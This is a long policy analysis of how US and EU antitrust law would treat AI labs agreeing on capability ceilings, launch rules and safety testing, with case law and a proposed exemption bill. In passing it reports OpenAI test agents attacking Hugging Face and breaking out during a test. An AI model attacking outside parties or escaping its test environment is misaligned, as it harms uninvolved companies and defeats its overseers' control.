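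The labs might escape the race without agreeing on anything, which weakens the first premise. Drug companies also hurry to be first, yet they haven't raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers hold them accountable for their failures. On that view, the problem with AI is weak accountability rather than competition itself. Being first may also matter less than the labs think, since a company that arrives second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and present their paper as an analysis of pessimistic cases.

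The second premise is true of long pauses but not of short ones. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber capabilities and Anthropic delayed a training run, each without waiting for its rivals. A year-long pause would be different. Felstead quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. But by the same reasoning, the coalition of four labs couldn't stop for long either, because open-weight developers are three to six months behind and would overtake it.

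The third premise holds up best. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July harmed a company that had no part in the test they were taking. Askell and colleagues add that some accidents could cost more than a company or its insurer could pay, which gives the company a reason to neglect them. Labs have some reason to prevent a catastrophe large enough to hurt them and their customers, but they would bear only a small part of the harm.

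The last step is the weakest, because the labs' shared preference for a limit is little evidence of whether the public would want one. A price war is also a collective action problem, as Askell and colleagues point out, and competition law exists partly to stop sellers from solving it. In the earlier example, the four labs would save $240 million by agreeing not to train better models, even if those models were harmless.

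Firms that cooperate for a good cause may do less for it. Maarten Pieter Schinkel and Yossi Spiegel showed in 2017 that companies that jointly decide how much to invest in greener products can invest less than they would as rivals. In their model, customers pay more for greener products, so competition rewards the investment. The result applies less well when the benefit goes to people other than the customers.

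Askell and colleagues themselves wanted companies to maintain an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing on research, which is less restrictive than a ceiling. They also compared self-regulation in the American chemical industry with self-regulation in nuclear power. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose penalties.

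### The engineers who would not bid

The leading US decision on safety as a defence is the Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. Its code of ethics forbade members to give a client any price that the client could compare with other engineers' prices before choosing an engineer. If the client insisted, the engineer had to withdraw.

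The society argued that bidding would push fees down and tempt engineers to do inferior work, which could endanger the public. The argument had some merit, because fees made up only about 5% of construction costs, while the engineers' decisions determined 50% to 80% of them. A client who saved on the design could easily lose more on the building.

The trial judge made no finding on whether competitive bidding had led to dangerous work, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that none was needed. The ban on bidding could protect the public only by keeping fees up, so defending it on safety grounds meant admitting that it harmed competition. The Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and under the rule of reason judges consider only how a restraint affects competition. Cars, drugs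 and aircraft parts can also kill people, and the Court thought that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute.

A capability ceiling makes the public safer only if it stops labs from competing to sell the most capable model, so a court might reject safety as a justification for it. The judge could treat even excellent evidence of the danger as irrelevant.

The labs might reply that they restrict only one kind of competition and still compete on price. The engineers similarly argued that their rule affected only the timing of competition, because a client could bargain over the fee after choosing an engineer. The Court answered that bargaining with one seller is no substitute for competition between several. The labs' argument would be somewhat stronger for a common launch date, since customers could compare all the labs' models from that day on, but customers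 would still lose whatever competition an earlier launch would have brought.

The Court did not object to a single firm acting cautiously. An engineer could refuse to quote a price before understanding the job, and a client could ignore price.

### College football

*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) looks more promising for the labs at first. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, capped the number of football games on television and limited each team to six appearances in two years. When a group of colleges negotiated a more generous contract with the broadcaster NBC, the NCAA threatened to discipline them in football and other sports.

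The NCAA's television plan limited output, but the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because football needs joint rules. The Court still struck the plan down because viewers saw fewer games, broadcasters paid more, and the NCAA showed no offsetting benefit to competition. The plan also didn't respond to what viewers wanted. On one weekend, a game between two of the country's top five teams aired on more than 200 stations and a game between two little-known teams aired on four, yet all four teams received the same fee.

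One passage of the decision resembles the labs' second premise. The Court reasoned that college football was distinctive because its players were unpaid and had to attend class. A college that adopted these rules alone might soon be unable to compete, so only mutual agreement could preserve them. A lab could make the same argument about careful testing. But the Court approved of the rules because they widened the choice open to fans and athletes. Testing standards might do the same for customers by offering them a safer product, but a capability ceiling removes a product they could have chosen.

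Meese (2022) argues that the special treatment of sports leagues contradicts basic antitrust principles, but agrees with the Court that some agreements between rivals can overcome market failures. If they can, it is hard to see why judges should look for such benefits only in sport.

The NCAA grew out of a safety crisis, but its members came to restrict what they paid for labour. Eighteen people died playing college football in 1905, and President Theodore Roosevelt called Harvard, Princeton and Yale together to review the rules. The NCAA emerged from that meeting, mainly to set standards for the game, but it also declared that players should not receive money. In 1948 it began to enforce limits on their pay by threatening to expel colleges that broke them. The amateur ideal had supporters who cared nothing for profit, so the NCAA wasn't simply a cartel in disguise, but critics of a safety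 coalition fear this kind of drift.

Some of those limits reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* (2021). Athletes had challenged rules that stopped colleges from offering education-related benefits such as graduate scholarships. The NCAA replied that its members served education, not commerce. *The Alston Case*, a law review article, describes this as a request for what was effectively a new judicial immunity. All nine justices refused. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the Court made no exception for restraints that serve "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition".

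The NCAA also couldn't escape scrutiny by calling a restraint a feature of its product, so labs couldn't escape it by describing what they sell as "AI below the ceiling". But defendants don't have to choose the least restrictive rule imaginable, and the NCAA lost because its rules were "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". *Antitrust Leading Case* (2021), a *Harvard Law Review* comment, recounts that the lower courts had accepted some limits on pay unrelated to education, which helped keep college sport distinct from professional sport. Fans valued that distinction, so a restraint has some chance if customers want what it protects.

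### What a US court might still accept

Labs can defend a restraint on competition if it is ancillary, meaning subordinate to a legitimate joint activity and reasonably necessary for it. The idea comes from an English case of 1711, in which a man who had sold his bakery promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise was local and temporary, and without it the bakery would have been worth less. Similarly, if two labs built a test for biological-weapons capability together, they could promise to keep what their engineers learned away from their product teams. An agreement to limit capabilities does not qualify, because the limit is its whole purpose.

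In a footnote to the engineers' case, the Court also mentioned lower courts that had let sellers restrict the marketing of hazardous products, provided competition didn't suffer. In one of those cases, a maker of professional hair products kept its dealers from selling them to the general public. A lab could similarly forbid resellers from offering its strongest hacking tools to unvetted customers. This restriction would apply to the lab's own distribution and require no promise from a rival.

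Cases on product standards are more useful to the labs. The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 it was about to approve plastic pipe for electrical wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 new members to vote at the annual meeting, and the proposal was defeated by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded a plastic pipe producer $3.8 million before tripling, according to Judge Lumbard's appeal opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988).

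Pitofsky's *Self Regulation and Antitrust* quotes the U.S. Supreme Court's remark that agreeing on a product standard is implicitly agreeing not to make or buy certain products. Courts tolerate this because good standards help buyers. But a standard must rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments", a phrase Gellhorn quotes from the decision, and the rules for setting it must prevent members with a stake in the outcome from biasing the process. The steel companies had followed all the association's rules, but the Court held that this wasn't enough because the rules lacked such safeguards.

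If the four labs alone voted on a safety standard, they would fail this test. They would do better if independent evaluators, insurers, business customers and open-weight developers held most of the votes. Including open-weight developers would be particularly useful, because the labs could otherwise write a standard that no open-weight model can meet.

A standard can also help customers get the safety they want. Suppose testing adds $1 a month to the cost of a subscription, and customers would pay $3 more for a model they knew had passed. They can't check whether it has, so a lab that tests properly earns less than one that only claims to. A shared test and a public mark for models that pass would let the lab that tests properly charge for the testing. A court would recognise this as a benefit to competition, especially if labs remained free to sell models without the mark.

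But customers will pay the $3 only to protect themselves, and few will pay to protect a stranger from someone else's cyberattack. The antitrust defence is therefore weakest when the victims are outside the market, even though the moral case for a joint limit is strongest then.

### The European defences

EU competition law has more room for aims other than competition. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice considered a Dutch bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule deprived clients of a service some of them wanted. The court still held that the rule fell outside the prohibition in Article 101, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. In 2006 the court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport. Labs could have hoped to extend this reasoning to a capability ceiling, though they have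 no public role comparable to the bar's.

The court narrowed this defence in its December 2023 *Superleague* judgment. FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, required clubs to get their approval before joining a new competition and could punish those that didn't. The court held that the *Wouters* reasoning doesn't apply to restrictions by object. Since the European Commission treated the car emissions agreement as a restriction by object, it might well treat a fixed ceiling the same way. The labs could answer that a limit on dangerous capabilities is too new for anyone to presume that it harms competition. If that failed, they could rely only on the exemption in Article 101(3).

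Firms that rely on the exemption in Article 101(3) of the EU treaty must prove all four of its conditions, including a fair share of the benefit for consumers. The washing-machine agreement (*CECED*, 1999) met them. Companies with more than 95% of European sales had agreed to stop making or importing the least energy-efficient machines. The Commission found that this restricted competition, partly because it took cheaper machines off the market, but it exempted the agreement. Buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months. The Commission also estimated that the environmental benefits were worth over seven times the extra cost of the machines, and it considered those benefits a fair share for consumers even if individual buyers gained nothing.

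### Why a floor passed where a ceiling might not

The washing-machine makers stopped selling their least efficient machines, and each remained free to build a more efficient machine than its rivals. Under a capability ceiling, labs would withhold their best models and lose the reason to improve them. Buyers of the washing machines also saved on electricity, while a business that can't buy a more capable model gets no comparable saving. The Commission could measure the energy savings in kilowatt-hours, whereas estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ enormously.

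In 2013, the Dutch competition authority considered a plan closer to a capability limit, in which electricity companies would together close five old coal-fired power stations. It objected because it estimated that higher electricity prices would cost consumers more than the cleaner air was worth to them.

Whether a capability ceiling is worth its cost depends largely on whose benefits count. Suppose a ceiling costs each of 50 million subscribers $48 a year in lost quality, or $2.4 billion in total. Suppose it also lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, and that the harm would fall equally on a billion people, including the subscribers. Society saves $10 billion a year in expected harm, about four times what subscribers lose. But each subscriber saves $10 a year in expected harm and loses $48 in quality.

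This ceiling might qualify under the reasoning of the washing-machine decision, but the Commission's 2023 guidelines are stricter. Under the guidelines, benefits to society count only to the extent that customers in the affected market share in them, and those customers must not end up worse off overall. To meet that test, the ceiling would have to cut the yearly risk by at least 4.8 percentage points, enough to be worth $48 to each subscriber. Someone who believes that danger is imminent might accept that figure, but the labs would have to prove it.

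### The four promises under both systems

The table treats the launch notice and the common launch date separately because they raise different problems.

| Promise | Best argument for it | Main obstacle in the US | Main obstacle in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability ceiling | It prevents harm to everyone | It may be illegal per se, and safety for bystanders doesn't count | Customers may not get a fair share |
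| Common earliest launch date | It removes the reason to rush tests | It may be illegal per se | It isn't indispensable, since a 30-day wait gives the same time for tests |
| 30 days' notice to rivals | Rivals can protect their systems | Evidence that it softens competition | An evaluator could pass on the warning without the date |
| Training-plan disclosure | Each lab sees that the others are holding back | Evidence that it softens competition | It may be a restriction by object, and an auditor could do the same job |

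The launch notice is the easiest to defend. It doesn't stop any lab from selling anything, a US court would probably apply the rule of reason, and a judge can count more secure products as a benefit to customers.

In the US, the capability ceiling is the hardest to defend, even though it has the best safety argument, because the labs may never get to make that argument. In the EU, where they could make it, the common launch date looks harder to defend. A ceiling might prevent a harm that no milder rule would, but it is difficult to think of a danger that requires four labs to launch on the same day.

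The labs could replace the capability ceiling with a minimum safety standard. No lab would release a model above the agreed score until the model's safeguards had passed an independent body's tests, and a lab that passed could release its model immediately. This resembles the washing-machine agreement, and customers would benefit directly from models that are harder to misuse. In the US, it would still be legally safer to let labs sell models that fail the tests, without the mark of approval, as long as they disclose the failure. But that would weaken the rule most against careless labs, which it is meant to restrain.

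Scholars disagree about whether judges should go further. Felstead sees some merit in the view that frontier AI is different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. A court might then be more lenient towards pauses that begin only when a model fails a test. The Dutch competition authority has favoured counting benefits to people outside the market when assessing some environmental agreements. Schinkel has warned that companies would use such a rule to raise prices in return for token improvements.

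Felstead's argument would be a good one to make to a legislature. In court, it has to overcome the engineers' case, in which the people under a badly designed bridge were also bystanders. No US court has considered a danger on the scale the labs describe. But the justices rejected the engineers' defence because they thought Congress, rather than competitors or the courts, should decide when a market is too dangerous for competition, not because the danger was too small.

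## Waivers, guidance and rules for keeping safety talks apart from commerce

Congress could make that decision in several ways, and the antitrust agencies can offer some reassurance without Congress. But an agency's promises don't bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers in *Buist*. Labs that want to limit their models together therefore need more legal protection than labs that only want to share security information.

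### What existing law offers

| Instrument | What it permits | Who supervises | What exposure remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | Any proposal the agency accepts | The agency, mainly before work starts | Lawsuits by customers and states, or a change of mind at the agency |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing, but no limits on output | Nobody from day to day; the companies file a notice | Rule-of-reason lawsuits for actual losses |
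| Section 708 of the Defense Production Act | An approved agreement that helps national defence | Federal officials, who chair and record the meetings | Anything outside the approved terms |
| 2015 cybersecurity law | Exchange of information about cyber threats and defences | Nobody | Any other subject, including limits on models |
| Proposed new exemption | Exchange of information about listed AI dangers, and joint delays or limits | The Justice Department, which receives notice but need not approve | Companies must prove their purpose in court |
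| A law that sets the limit itself | Obeying the limit | A regulator | Side agreements between companies |

The first five do nothing to protect a lab from EU competition law.

A company that asks for a business review letter describes its plan, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC's advisory opinions work similarly. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2020 letter about Avanci, which planned to license many companies' 5G patents as a package. The department thought the plan unlikely to harm competition, and treated each patent owner's freedom to license separately as a key safeguard. By the same reasoning, a joint safety test would be easier to clear if each lab could still launch whenever it chose.

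Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors advised the sponsors of the new exemption, objects that letters and opinions often take months. But the agencies can answer faster when they choose to. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days of getting the information they needed, and in early April the Justice Department cleared joint work by medical suppliers.

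The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is the law under which companies registered the research ventures that Sovinsky and Duso studied. It guarantees that courts judge such ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that file a notice pay actual damages rather than triple damages. In the earlier example of ten million subscribers who each lost $8, the labs would owe $80 million, not $240 million. But Felstead points out that the act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it could cover a shared test but not a capability ceiling.

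Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 could protect labs that agree on a capability ceiling. If the President finds a possible threat to national defence, companies can make a voluntary agreement with government approval. The Attorney General must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The companies then have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims for whatever the agreement covers. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let companies coordinate pandemic supplies. Congress wrote the law mainly to increase the production of goods, so it doesn't fit a slowdown well, but a delay that gave electric utilities time to repair their software might qualify.

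Section 708 comes close to the government-mediated talks that Amodei requested, but it needs a willing President and a formal procedure. Informal encouragement from officials isn't enough. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and supported their scheme to buy up surplus petrol. The US Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how to get it. The self-regulation accord that tech leaders signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 wouldn't by itself give them immunity either.

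The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets rivals exchange warnings about attacks and ways to stop them. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the Act already covers some AI safety research. But it doesn't protect exchanges of prices, customer lists or information about future competitive planning, which plainly includes training plans. The law also lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because Congress didn't renew it in time.

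A law that set a ceiling on capabilities would remove the antitrust problem for labs that obeyed it, but not the economic problem. A ceiling lowers the innovation hazard by the same amount whether the labs or Congress chose it, and a legal ceiling would also hold back outsiders whose cheap models limit the labs' prices. The law would at least need to let a regulator set the limit rather than the labs. Congress let industries write their own codes in the 1930s, which may have taught steel producers to collude.

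### The proposed exemption

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the main bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), in July. A House version appeared the same day with five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026).

The bill lists six kinds of danger:

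- theft, distillation or weaponisation of AI by a hostile state
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- loss of human oversight
- self-improvement that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms
- weak security that creates such a risk, or that lets a hostile state in

Companies could exchange information about these dangers. They could also agree to delay or limit the training and release of models if they first told the Justice Department which danger they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of their conduct had another purpose.

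The four labs' ceiling might qualify, but it concerns automated AI research, so the labs would have to say which other harm they expected that research to lead to. Their common launch date seems much less likely to qualify, since testers don't need it.

Earlier drafts gave the government more control. One on file with the House Rules Committee (2026) required notice to the FTC as well as the Attorney General. Another, which Schiff and Banks had offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill, appears in the Congressional Record (2026) for July 13. It would have let the Attorney General seek an injunction against companies that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", even if they meant well. That phrase was gone ten days later. Under the current text, once the labs have proved their purpose, the government can apparently stop them only by showing that their agreement would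 make the dangers worse. A ceiling that cost subscribers billions of dollars would then survive even if it reduced the danger only slightly.

The bill also says that it doesn't permit price-fixing or exchanges of price information, but it applies this only to information sharing, not to joint delays. Senator Adam Schiff's office, in *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists price-fixing among the things that stay illegal, without making that distinction. The gap is probably harmless, since labs could hardly prove that a price agreement had only a safety purpose. The list's omission of customer lists and future competitive planning, both named in the 2015 law, is more worrying because labs could argue that the bill lets them exchange training plans.

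Notices to the Justice Department would stay secret, whereas the department publishes its business review letters. There is good reason to hide the details of a dangerous capability, but much less reason to hide from customers that four companies have agreed to hold back a product. The bill also sets no end date for such an agreement.

The bill's provisions on distillation could have a large commercial effect. Just Security cites testimony by Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation has helped cut the lead to 4 to 6 months. If joint action restored the old lead, customers would wait perhaps a year longer for a cheap equivalent of each new model. The labs would still qualify for the exemption, because it depends on their purpose, not on the effect on prices. Meserole also testified that antitrust concerns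 have kept the Forum's members from discussing how to counter distillation, which is a drawback of the present law if the copied models lack safeguards.

Felstead would also protect joint limits, but more narrowly. He would amend the research act to allow limits tied to specific safety triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. This would fill most of the gaps in the Senate bill.

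### Where policy stands

The antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. On February 23, 2026, they opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines and took comments until April 24. Just Security reported in August that the agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security. In November, most members of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel were asking for such guidance.

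The old guidelines generally treated a collaboration as safe if its members' combined market share was 20% or less. ICLE wants that threshold back, with 25% for joint research, as in the EU. This could help small developers share the cost of safety tests, but not Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose combined share of business spending is 95%, according to Menlo Ventures. ICLE would also allow data sharing at any market share if an independent third party ran it, the data were aggregated or anonymised, every firm could take part on equal terms, and nobody shared current prices, output, capacity or business plans.

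*Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (Abbott, 2026) goes further on safety work. Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel now at the market-oriented Mercatus Center, argues that uncertainty is especially harmful in new technologies, because the products and standards that firms give up may never appear. He wants the agencies to say that they ordinarily won't challenge joint safety tests and technical standards. But he excludes naked agreements on output and any exchange of sensitive information that the work doesn't require. Even the submissions that most favor collaboration would therefore not protect the four labs' ceiling, and they probably wouldn't protect the labs' quarterly training plans either.

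The Chamber's panel mostly opposed an exemption. Several members thought that guidance or a prompt business review letter would be enough, and one preferred to regulate developers in advance. Another warned that agencies shouldn't weigh safety against competition at all, because of the engineers' case. This seriously limits what guidance can do, since an agency's promise not to sue over a ceiling doesn't make the ceiling lawful.

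Hanley and Rao consider the industry's request a ruse, but still think companies can hold properly structured safety talks while they wait for better leadership in Washington. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller starts from a friendlier position and reaches a similar practical conclusion. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he says existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. That seems right for tests and warnings, but is much harder to believe for a joint limit on what the labs sell.

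FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he isn't hostile to guidance, but he is wary of an exemption. On September 15, three days after Amodei's essay, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations together. He was concerned that regulation would keep out challengers while the exemption let the incumbents cooperate. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

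The earlier hazard calculation supports his point about combining regulation with a joint ceiling. Outsiders contributed 0.10 to the innovation hazard and the four labs contributed 0.15. If regulation removed the outsiders' part and a joint ceiling removed the labs' part, the effective discount factor would rise from 0.7125 to 0.95, far above the 0.75 needed for price collusion.

The labs seem to have persuaded few people since then. Law360 reported on October 7 that they had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, the request the administration called "moat-digging". *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) had reported in September that senators at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists the separate Senate bill as in the Judiciary Committee.

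The FTC is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the news came a day after the White House accord. But the inquiry began in the summer and concerns unfair or deceptive acts, according to *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), so it isn't evidence that the FTC suspects collusion. The inquiry also covers METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) said the agency would probably demand information within weeks. The government may therefore ask to see secrets that labs have given an evaluator.

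### Testing the design rules

Whatever instrument the labs use, the rules of the coalition will do more than the legal label to decide whether customers pay for it.

| Rule | Route to collusion it closes | What it costs in safety |
|---|---|---|
| An outside evaluator reports only pass or fail | Rivals learn early how good a model is | Labs learn less from one another's tests |
| Labs exchange no prices or product plans | Labs settle on a price, or prepare for a rival's launch | Very little |
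| Labs see only old or combined data | Rivals detect secret discounts sooner | Labs can't check on one another in time |
| Only a named danger triggers a limit | Labs stop competing on quality in general | Nobody may have named the next danger |
| Every limit has an end date | Labs get used to selling similar models | The danger may last longer than the limit |
| New firms can join | Labs write rules that outsiders can't meet | More people learn about dangerous flaws |
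| The coalition publishes its minutes | Labs give one another private assurances | Attackers can read them, and engineers may speak less freely |

Announcing that a model has passed its evaluation can reveal an upcoming launch. If the evaluator announces in March that lab A has passed, lab B can start preparing a price cut. The evaluator should therefore announce a pass on the day the model goes on sale. A lab that undercut the others would then keep its full head start, which in the earlier example was enough to make price collusion fail. When a model fails, labs with similar models must hear sooner. The evaluator can tell them what to stop without saying whose model failed, although with only four labs they may guess.

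A rule against discussing prices and product plans is hard to enforce. It works better if the people who set prices and launch dates never attend the talks. The Senate bill requires internal controls on how a company uses what it learns, and Abbott suggests "clean rooms", where a restricted group handles sensitive data.

**Old or combined data.** Combining data won't work here, as a former US agency rule for health care surveys shows. The rule required an independent party to collect data that was more than three months old and came from at least five contributors, none supplying over 25%. Four equal labs would just meet the 25% limit but fail the five-contributor test, and the three largest real labs would fail both.

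Sharing only old data is a better safeguard against price collusion. If the four labs' ceiling removed their own part of the innovation hazard and left the outsiders' 0.10, collusion could survive a detection lag of about 5.5 months at most, so year-old figures would arrive too late to sustain it. If regulation removed the outsiders' part too, the longest lag would be almost 17 months, and a one-year delay wouldn't be enough to prevent collusion. The evaluator needs live figures even if the labs see only old ones, because year-old data can't be used to detect a training run that is breaking the rules today.

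A trigger limited to a named danger leaves labs free to win customers with a model that is better at everything else. In the example, price collusion fails as long as the innovation hazard stays above about 0.21 a quarter, so a ceiling that lowered it from 0.25 to 0.22 would not enable price collusion. But people would have to foresee the danger in order to name it, and few would have listed a swarm of test agents attacking Hugging Face. A short waiting period for every new model would give testers a chance to find dangers nobody had foreseen.

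**An end date** for a limit may make collusion collapse early. If labs know when the limit will end and expect a race afterward, each will want to cut its price before the others do. This works only if the labs don't expect an automatic renewal. Six months is reasonable for the four labs, because by then the open-weight developers will have reached the same level and the limit will protect far fewer people.

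The most important developers outside the coalition are Chinese, and the Senate bill is partly about keeping American technology from them. Membership usually brings both access to the test and details of unfixed flaws. The coalition could instead let any developer submit a model for the test, and share those details only with companies that have good security.

The coalition could publish its minutes after 90 days, with dangerous details removed, and give the Justice Department a full transcript immediately. The minutes should record decisions already taken and omit plans, because publishing plans can make collusion easier, as it did when airlines posted fares that were not yet on sale.

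### The four labs' pact, redrafted

With the design rules applied, the labs' ceiling, launch promise and exchange of training plans become:

1. **Evaluator.** Each lab signs its own contract with an independent evaluator. The labs hold a minority of seats on the board that appoints the evaluator and sets the tests.
2. **Safeguards.** The evaluator gets 30 days with each finished model. If a model scores above the agreed level on the test of automated AI research, the lab won't release it, or use it to develop other models, until its safeguards pass. The lab can then launch without waiting for anyone.
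3. **Launches.** No lab tells another when it will launch. The evaluator passes on warnings without naming the lab or the date.
4. **Training plans.** Labs send their plans only to the evaluator, which reports breaches to the board. Figures that show how much computing power serves customers stay private for at least a year.
5. **Meetings.** Nobody who sets prices, sells to customers or chooses launch dates attends, and nobody discusses those subjects.
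6. **Expiry.** The board states which harm the agreed level should prevent. The level lapses after six months unless the board publishes new evidence for keeping it.
7. **Entry and records.** Any developer can have its models tested on the same terms. The board publishes its minutes after 90 days.

The new pact gives up some safety because it lets labs train very capable models and keep them in-house, whereas the old ceiling stopped labs from training them. Keeping a model in-house doesn't help if somebody steals it, or if it breaks out during a test as OpenAI's agents did. The board could require stronger security before a large training run starts, but a lab that met the requirement could still train the model.

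Customers do much better under the safeguards clause than under the old ceiling. A lab that learns how to make a capable model safe can sell it first, so labs still have a reason to compete. If no lab can pass the test, the clause works like the old ceiling, but only for six months at a time unless the board finds new evidence.

The Justice Department could clear most of this with a business review letter. The safeguards clause is harder to clear because it still jointly limits what the labs release. It would need section 708, a new exemption or a law that imposed the same duty, and the administration's response in October makes the first two seem unlikely soon. Until one of these is in place, the labs would have to rely on a voluntary test with a public mark, which wouldn't stop a careless lab.
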